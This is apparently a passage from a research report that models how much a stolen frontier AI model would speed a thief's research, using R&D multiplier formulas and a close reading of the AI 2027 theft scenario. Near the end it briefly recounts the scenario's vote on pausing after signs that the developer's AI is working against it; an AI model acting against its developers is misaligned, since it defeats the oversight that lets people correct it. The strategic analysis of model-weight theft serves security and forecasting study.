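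The thief also needs the teacher at particular stages of training. Ai2 trained its base model for 47 days before starting post-training. If a thief steals a model at the start of a similar run and saves the stolen model's worked answers for post-training, more than a third of the four months will have passed before the thief uses them. By then, open-weight models will have improved, and the thief could have waited for one of those instead.

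Stealing a model before its release gives the thief a longer lead, because researchers measure the lag of open models from the day the closed model comes out. If that lag is four months and the victim keeps a finished model private for three, a thief who copies it immediately has seven months before a free equivalent appears. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to several models before their release.

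The head start might be even longer if the victim never releases the model. Open-weight developers allegedly keep up partly by collecting answers from their rivals' public services, which they can't do with a model that isn't available to the public. They would have to reach its level through their own work or by learning from weaker models.

A private model still loses its value as a teacher eventually, because other developers' models keep improving whether or not the victim releases its own. It also has to start well ahead of the released models to be useful. A version that is private only because the victim is still testing it may be barely better than what customers can already buy.

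## Calculating how much sooner the next model arrives

The evidence so far is measured in test scores, chip-hours and lines of code. A short formula can convert these into the number of months by which the next model arrives sooner. Nobody knows the right inputs for a real theft, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out which inputs matter.

### From saved work to saved months

Let D be the number of months a developer would need to bring its next model to a given level without any AI help. If model-written data and grades remove d months of that work, D − d months remain. If AI help with research also makes the developer v times as fast, the time to the next model is

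$$T=\frac{D-d}{v}$$

The R&D progress multiplier, m, applies only to progress from better algorithms. If s is the share of progress that comes from algorithms at the unaided pace, then

$$v=(1-s)+s\,m$$

Suppose the next model would take nine months unaided and, as *AI 2027* assumes, algorithms account for half of progress. If the stolen model has a multiplier of 1.5 and removes no work outright, v is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25. The next model then takes 9/1.25 = 7.2 months.

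The theft saves less than the full 1.8 months because the thief already had other tools. If those tools had a multiplier of 1.3, v would have been 1.15 without the theft, and the model would have taken 7.8 months. In that case, the theft saves about 0.6 months, or 19 days.

Running the stolen model also takes chips away from experiments. If it uses 20% of the thief's research compute, and research output is proportional to the square root of compute, output falls to √0.8, or 89%, of what it would have been. The multiplier drops from 1.5 to 1.34, the next model takes 7.7 months, and the theft saves about 0.1 months, or four days.

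A much better model would easily make up for the chips needed to run it. With a multiplier of 3 and the same loss of chips, the next model takes 4.9 months and the theft saves 2.9 months. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI has raised the company's overall pace to about 1.7 times what it was with the tools of 2024 and 2025. If s is one half, that corresponds to a multiplier of 2.4 over those tools. A multiplier of 3 is therefore high but not absurd for a thief with everything else that Anthropic has.

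The table also shows the savings if the stolen model's data and grades remove one month of work. They are measured in months, compared with the 7.8 months the thief would have needed with its existing tools.

| Stolen model's multiplier | Research compute used to run it | Saving if d = 0 | Saving if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | None | 3.3 | 3.8 |
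| 3 | 20% | 2.9 | 3.5 |

At a multiplier of 1.5, removing one month of work saves more time than all the research assistance. But d counts only work that the thief's other teachers and graders would not have removed. DeepSeek's two reinforcement-learning runs for R1 took a combined total of under twelve days, so a month is a high estimate for d unless frontier runs are much longer.

### Which assumptions matter

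The time saved depends mostly on how much better the stolen model is than the thief's existing tools. If the thief had no AI tools, a multiplier of 1.5 would save it 1.8 months. If its tools already gave it a multiplier of 1.45, the theft would save about four days, even before accounting for running costs.

The share of progress due to algorithms, s, matters much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Excluding one for small models, they range from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 10 per year, with the highest coming from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 2026 paper also cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year. Together these figures put s between about 0.4 and 0.6, which changes the saving in the first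 example only between about 0.5 and 0.7 months.

How much compute to deduct for running the stolen model depends on what the thief would have used instead. The calculation assumes that the existing tools use none of the thief's research chips, which is roughly true of a paid service that runs on someone else's hardware. If the thief would otherwise have run a free model on a fifth of its own research compute, both options use the same share, and the saving returns to 0.6 months.

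A thief could slow its own research by giving the stolen model too much compute. At a multiplier of 1.5, the benefit disappears once the model uses a quarter of research compute, because 1.5 × √0.75 is about 1.3, the same multiplier as with the existing tools. A sensible thief would run fewer copies long before that point.

Finally, the formula assumes that AI help can shorten every part of the project. If three of the nine months are a pretraining run of fixed length, only the other six can shrink, and the saving in the first example falls from 0.6 months to 0.4.

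### When experiments are the bottleneck

The square-root rule is a guess about how much research depends on experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily research labour, whether human or AI, and computing power for experiments can replace each other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so a team with few chips can make up for the shortage with more careful thought. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour adds less and less unless more chips come with it. If σ is 0, research needs them in fixed proportions.

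A standard formula for research effort, F, is

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

K is computing power, L is labour, and γ is the weight of computing power. The next table shows the formula's results when both inputs start with equal weight and only labour grows. The row for σ = 1 is the square-root rule.

| σ | Effort with 2 times the labour | 10 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
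|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.83 figure comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which calculates that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Demirer and colleagues estimated the 0.25 figure for ordinary software work.

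Most of the debate about σ concerns enormous increases in AI labour, for which the rows of the table differ hugely. A theft increases AI labour by much less. If a stolen model does twice as much research work as a free one, the first three rows give nearly the same answer. σ matters to a thief mainly if it is close to zero, because then better AI researchers add almost nothing.

Research labour can have its own bottlenecks if some tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better AI technology that does more research per chip and better AI technology that takes over tasks only people could do before. In the paper's economic model, tasks are complements, so the shortage of human time limits the gains from doing AI's existing tasks more cheaply. A thief would therefore gain more from an AI model that can choose good experiments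 than from one that writes the same code as a free model, only more cheaply. The economic model omits the computing power needed for experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, allow for such bottlenecks when they guess that making coding 100 times as fast would make algorithmic research about 5 times as fast. This is still optimistic under Amdahl's law, which limits the total speed-up by the parts that stay slow and gives *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* its title. If everything except coding takes as long as before, coding would have to fill about 80% of the original schedule to produce a fivefold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect teams to adapt, for instance by changing which experiments they run first.

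### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

They looked at how companies responded to prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies reacted by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests the two are good substitutes. In symbols,

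$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}+\text{constant}$$

where H is the number of employees, w is their wage and r is the price of computing power. A regression on the 27 observations gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of computing power. Researchers often need to test an idea on a model close to the size of the best ones, and those models keep growing. A company that has ten times as many chips, but trains models that need ten times as much computing power, can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ for the same companies is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and experiments almost perfect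 complements.

The available data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Wu's later work with Denain found nearly the reverse, with final training runs taking under a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing budget that year. An error of the same size in every year would matter little, but the true ratio may have changed over time, and the second version in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

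The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. The data also end before AI did much research work, so they show how companies traded off chips against human researchers, not against AI.

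A more general argument against a σ near zero is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit on progress. This argument is weaker if progress depends on frontier-sized experiments, because companies have used much of their extra computing power to make each model bigger.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. An AI company could help improve the data by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

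### A thief with fewer chips than the victim

Most plausible thieves have fewer chips than the company they steal from, so the same number of AI agents takes a larger share of the thief's computing power. If the thief has a tenth of the victim's research chips, a group of agents that takes 2.5% of the victim's supply would take 25% of the thief's, which is the break-even point for a multiplier of 1.5.

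Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers, so the 20% in the worked example is an assumption. To give some idea of the scale, an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's AI spending rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. Two hundred researchers spending that much on 250 working days would spend $30 million a year, about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year. A thief's cost could be lower if OpenAI's figure uses customer prices.

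If labour and experiments are strong complements, a thief short of chips gains little from the extra research labour a stolen model provides. To help much, the model would have to reduce the computing power the research needs, by designing smaller experiments, predicting results or finding bugs before a run begins. A thief with plenty of chips but few good researchers would gain far more from the same weights.

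The thief may also be unable to find the most valuable improvements. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at scale also need the most computing power to find and check. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for models at the frontier, but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If so, an algorithm that works well for the victim might do little for a thief that can't train at the same scale.

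However, this pattern might reflect what researchers have been looking for. Companies that expect more chips every year have little reason to search for methods that work best without additional chips. A thief could use its stolen model to search for those methods. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same possibility for any developer with a fixed supply of computing power, but nobody has measured how much such a search would find.

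### How soon the advantage expires

The formula so far assumes that the stolen model stays better than the thief's alternatives for the whole project. A lead at the frontier rarely lasts that long. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. But according to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top spot between then and June 2026, and the median time there was about seven weeks.

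Seven weeks somewhat understates how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI counts any rise in the highest score as a change at the top, even if the difference is within the margin of error or the company has only overtaken its own model. A stolen model also stays useful after another company releases a better model that the thief can't get. The thief's advantage ends when its own model, an open-weight model or a service it can use becomes as good as the stolen one.

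To include this, suppose the alternatives reach the stolen model's level after E months, and the thief's pace would then have been the same without the theft. If v₁ is the pace with the stolen model and v₀ is the earlier pace without it, the theft saves

$$E\times\frac{v_1-v_0}{v_1}$$

as long as E is shorter than the project. With paces of 1.25 and 1.15, each month of advantage saves 0.08 months, or about two and a half days. If the advantage lasts only seven weeks, the theft saves four days. If it lasts four months, roughly the average lag of open-weight models, the theft saves ten days instead of nineteen. If it lasts seven, as in the earlier example of a model stolen before its release, the theft saves seventeen.

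All these savings figures leave out running costs and assume that the alternatives catch up all at once on the last day. If the alternatives close the gap steadily, the theft saves about half as much.

How long the advantage lasts matters just as much for a better model. With a multiplier of 3 and no running costs, an advantage that lasts four months saves 1.7 months, while one that lasts for the whole project saves 3.3. A thief could therefore gain more from a somewhat weaker model that stays ahead for longer.

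### Whether a head start grows

Once the thief has built a successor better than the stolen model, the stolen model has little left to add, but the thief keeps the head start. If the successor arrives a month early, the thief can also start on the next model a month early, using the successor to help build it.

That doesn't make the saving grow from one generation to the next, because without the theft, the thief would have had the same successor a month later and could have used it in the same way. If everything depended on the thief's own work, each later model would also arrive one month early. In practice, later models would probably arrive less than a month early, because the thief's next shipment of chips and other companies' open models and published methods would still arrive on their original dates.

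The gap in capability on a given date can still widen, if progress is speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own improvement with no increase in staff or chips. Their model is a loop with three links: better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

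$$r\times\varepsilon_R\times\varepsilon_C>1$$

Here r is the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The term ε_R is the proportional increase in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ε_C is the number of points the index rises when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

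The same condition determines what happens to a thief's head start, which is the gap between the company's algorithms and what they would have been without the theft, given the same staff and chips on each date. Below the threshold, the company's better algorithms lead it into harder problems faster than its better model can help with them, so the gap gradually closes. Above the threshold, the gap widens.

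Cunningham and colleagues set ε_C at 6.5. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, progress would accelerate by itself if each point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase per point from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point.

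They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times would give only 6% per point. With either figure, a thief's head start would shrink over time.

The threshold is much less certain than the comparison suggests. If algorithms have improved 10-fold a year, the highest estimate, while research effort has tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent rise in what each point is worth. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

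Another way to choose m is to use the same figures. Closed models led open ones by about 8 points in May 2026. At 9% per point, a thief who replaced the best open model with the best closed one would double its research effort per person. By the square-root rule, that makes algorithmic progress 1.4 times as fast, so a multiplier of 1.3 becomes 1.84. The theft would then save about a month and a half on a nine-month project, or one month after the 20% charge for running costs. If open models caught up after four months, the saving before running costs would be about three weeks. These savings are probably overestimates, because the 9% is probably too high.

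Any acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training overall 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of model development where results are easy to check.

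*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. METR's tests on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, support this comparison. METR estimated that people put in about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% of extra speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 each to speed up code that people had already improved many times. The models found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that gains mostly stopped after the first few thousand dollars.

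In the formula for the thief, this kind of help belongs in d, not m, because the stolen model would make one batch of easy improvements and the thief's researchers would then continue at their old pace. The batch could be larger than a frontier developer's, since the thief's code may have more room for easy improvements. But a free model could probably find many of them too.

Each round of improvement also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between a capability improvement and the extra research it makes possible, and allows for some of the benefit being lost during development. The thief has to train the successor, test it and fit it into the team's work before it can help with the next one. The longer this takes, the more time other developers have to release an equally good model.

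A developer can partly overcome these limits by earning more money from a better model and spending it on chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make progress accelerate even when better algorithms alone would not. A thief that can't buy advanced chips at any price would gain much less from the loop, however well its successor model sold.

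## Scenarios in which a state steals a model to speed its research

A scenario about a stolen model has to describe the months after the theft, so its writers must choose values for the formula's multiplier, its baseline and the date on which the advantage expires. The most detailed such scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain loses a model to DeepCent, a stand-in for China's leading AI company.

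### What the thief gains in *AI 2027*

The table shows OpenBrain's R&D progress multiplier and how DeepCent is doing.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5, with Agent-1 | – |
| Mid-2026 | – | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | 3, with Agent-2 | – |
| February 2027 | – | Steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4, with Agent-3 | – |
| June 2027 | 10 | – |
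| August 2027 | 25 | Multiplier of 10, two months behind |

*AI 2027* estimates that China could speed up its research by "nearly 50%" by stealing Agent-1 in early 2026. That is almost the full speedup from using Agent-1, which implies that DeepCent's existing tools gave it almost none. Yet in the same months of the story, an open-weight model at least as good as OpenBrain's previous one is available, and OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public. If DeepCent's existing tools already gave it a multiplier of 1.3, as in the earlier examples, the theft would speed up its research by only 15%.

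China waits and steals Agent-2, which OpenBrain has not released. DeepCent is about six months behind, so its own tools are presumably about as good as OpenBrain's were in August 2026, when the multiplier was between 1.5 and 2. If algorithms account for half of progress, switching to Agent-2 would make DeepCent about 33% to 60% faster overall, without accounting for the chips needed to run it.

By August 2027, DeepCent has cut its lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two, but its algorithms are further behind than before. DeepCent now makes algorithmic progress at 10 times the unaided pace, as OpenBrain did in June. OpenBrain has spent the two months since then working at 10 to 25 times the unaided pace, so its lead is worth 20 to 50 months of unaided progress. The earlier six-month lead, at 1.5 times the unaided pace, was worth nine months.

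*AI 2027* has no branch in which the theft fails, so it's hard to say how much Agent-2 helped DeepCent catch up. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its multiplier in August would have been about 3 instead of 10. By that comparison, the theft would account for four months of progress. But by then China has also pooled its companies' chips and researchers, and its spies have passed on some of OpenBrain's methods. DeepCent's research also still depends on Agent-2 itself, with some extra post-training, and DeepCent doesn't have to train its own models until August. The four months therefore mostly measure what a thief can do by running and improving the stolen model, and are little evidence of how much sooner a successor arrives.

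DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has about half the computing power. Its chips are also slower on average, of several kinds, and harder to program, according to a footnote in the copy of the scenario that the user Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the footnote, Agent-2 fixes much of this, and within about a month DeepCent gets nearly as much use out of each chip as the American companies do.

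The earlier calculation left out this kind of help. If a thief's chips do useful work 30% of the time and the stolen model raises that to 40%, the thief can run a third more experiments for as long as it keeps those chips. The month is a guess, but Claude's two-hour diagnosis of Anthropic's crashing training jobs makes it easier to believe. A good open-weight model could presumably do some of the same work.

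DeepCent's copy also starts to become outdated immediately, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day with data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month after the theft.

In the story, Russia's spies routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no notable AI project. Stolen weights would be of little use to it too, since tripling the pace of a very small research programme doesn't produce a frontier model.

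### Steal now or wait

In mid-2026, China's leaders in the story think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too hard to break into.

The previous section's formula gives a rough estimate of the time each theft would save. Suppose the thief's own models trail the victim's by six months, so either stolen model would stay ahead of them for that long. Stealing Agent-1, with a multiplier of 1.5 compared with 1.3 for the thief's existing tools, saves about two weeks. Stealing Agent-2, with a multiplier of 3 compared with 1.5, saves two and a quarter months. On these figures, a thief with a single attempt should wait for Agent-2 unless it expects its chance of success to fall to about a fifth of today's level.

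A real thief would have to guess all of these numbers, including how fast the victim's security will improve. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, expected American companies to do little about security in 2025, partly because open-weight models were so close behind. He estimated that a top-priority government effort would then need about 12 months to raise security from a level that stops criminal gangs to one that stops the most capable states. In his forecast, that effort is partly a response to the theft of Agent-2. If so, the thief has another reason to wait, because delaying the theft also delays the improvements in security.

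But Dean expects companies to guard their models better as the models become more useful for research, so the best models to steal will also be the hardest to get. A thief can also wait too long. According to another footnote in Manuel's copy, once OpenBrain has taken its first countermeasures, stealing Agent-3 in a similar way would take more than three months. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 to 10 between March and June, so the thief would end up with a badly outdated model.

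### Banerjee's argument for stealing an unreleased model

Banerjee makes the general case in a few lines. A country that stole his imagined internal model, with its multiplier of 5, could speed up its own AI research fivefold, which would make it "dramatically easier" to leapfrog the leader. The argument needs four premises:

1. The unreleased model greatly speeds up its owner's research.
2. The multiplier comes with the weights.
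3. The thief has enough chips to run as many copies as it needs.
4. The model stays ahead of the thief's alternatives for long enough to matter.

Unreleased models seem to speed up their owners' research, but nobody has shown a multiplier of 5. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a multiplier of about 2.4 relative to the tools of 2024 and 2025. Even if a stolen model had a true multiplier of 5, the thief's overall pace would rise by a factor of only 2.6, assuming its existing tools had a multiplier of 1.3 and algorithms account for half of progress.

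A thief would also probably not get the whole multiplier from the weights alone, because a developer's speed also depends on its staff, code and records. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, but removing its human researchers would still halve its pace of research. DeepCent has researchers too, but they know less about OpenBrain's work. DeepCent is a poor example of a thief with only the weights, though, because China's spies have been collecting OpenBrain's secrets for years.

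Banerjee suggests that if a developer trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief might learn some of the developer's methods by asking the model. A reader replied that current models probably haven't been trained on such documents.

A shortage of chips may limit a thief's experiments more than its ability to run the model. OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. A thief with half the chips could run just as many copies on 12% of its own supply. But it could not run as many experiments, and by the square-root rule it would get about 70% as much research done with the same labour.

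How long the model stays ahead depends largely on whether its owner releases it. Banerjee thinks a released model is worth less because open-weight models follow closely behind. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months and says it has been stable for several years, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four. In *AI 2027*, other American companies release models close to the level of OpenBrain's January coding model in July, so DeepCent has about five months before customers can buy something similar. Banerjee adds that a model that doesn't help with research may not be worth stealing at all, since the victim would tighten its security afterwards and the thief might have used up its one chance. (He wouldn't be surprised if thieves had many chances, because "security is hard".)

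Even if all four premises are true, the thief would not necessarily overtake the victim. The victim has the same model, probably more chips, and a newer model on the way. The thief can get ahead only if it has some other advantage or the victim slows down. In *AI 2027*, the theft makes a slowdown harder to choose. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, describes a committee's vote on whether OpenBrain, the victim, should pause after signs that its AI is working against it. China is only a few months behind because of the theft, and in one of the two endings the committee votes to keep racing.

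### How the assumptions have fared

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a blog post that calls the scenario "way off", predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027. If that's right, a stolen model would give its thief new capabilities but hardly speed up its research. METR's finding that AI has probably made Anthropic's progress considerably faster counts against the prediction, though it could still come true, and people may disagree about what "meaningfully" means.

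The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has also checked the scenario against events. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later update by the group raised this to between 70% and 90%. The next table gives the group's own judgement of how some assumptions that matter for a theft have held up.

| Assumption | Judgement in 2026 |
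|---|---|
| China's best models are about six months behind | Basically right (about seven months) |
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Still reasonable |
| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | Apparently hasn't happened |
| By mid-2026, the leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Probably not, though protection of the weights may be better |
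| Other American companies are three to nine months behind the leader | More like zero to two months |

In AI 2027, DeepCent can work at half OpenBrain's pace only because it has nearly all of China's AI chips by August 2027. China's AI companies have not merged, so one that stole a model today would have only a fraction of those chips. However, the close race between American companies makes timing a theft easier, because if one company detects an attempt and tightens its security, another has a model that is almost as good.

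Research speed-ups were at first much smaller than the scenario assumed. The AI Futures Project says it set the value for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published its first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

The actual speedup from AI may have caught up with the scenario's since then. *AI 2027* has a multiplier of 1.9 at the end of 2026, and METR's estimates for Anthropic in October imply 2.4, though that figure is very uncertain. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimated in the AI Futures Project's later update that AI made coding at AI companies only about twice as fast, and coding is the part of research where AI helps most.

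A theft would be worth much more once AI can do all of a developer's coding, as Agent-3 can by March 2027 in the story. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

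### What scenarios and tabletop exercises can show

Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* tries to get the most important points right and then fills in details that its writers knew were individually unlikely. A story that always picks the most likely event would be too calm. It would never include something with a 3% chance of happening each month, although the chance of that happening at least once in three years is about two in three. So the theft in February 2027 doesn't mean that the writers thought a theft in that particular month was likely.

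Writing the events in order shows the timing the theft depends on, which a list of reasons to steal weights, like Banerjee's, can leave out. Agent-2 has to be useful for research before OpenBrain's security becomes good enough to protect it. China has to have gathered its chips by then, or the model would have little to speed up. DeepCent has to get Agent-2 working before OpenBrain's newer models make it obsolete.

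The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved and respond to one another's moves. These exercises can suggest whether a government would wait for a better model, or how the victim would retaliate. They can't measure how much a stolen model speeds up research, because someone has to set the speedup before the players can react to it.

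Lifland says that making the acceleration in the written scenario twice as fast or slow would have required extensive rewriting, so the writers made few changes. Their forecasts of the acceleration mainly explained their reasoning and did not determine the plot. The forecasts of computing power came earlier and were easier to fit in, so DeepCent's shortage of chips has more research behind it than its multiplier of 10. The writers think AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than it does in the story.
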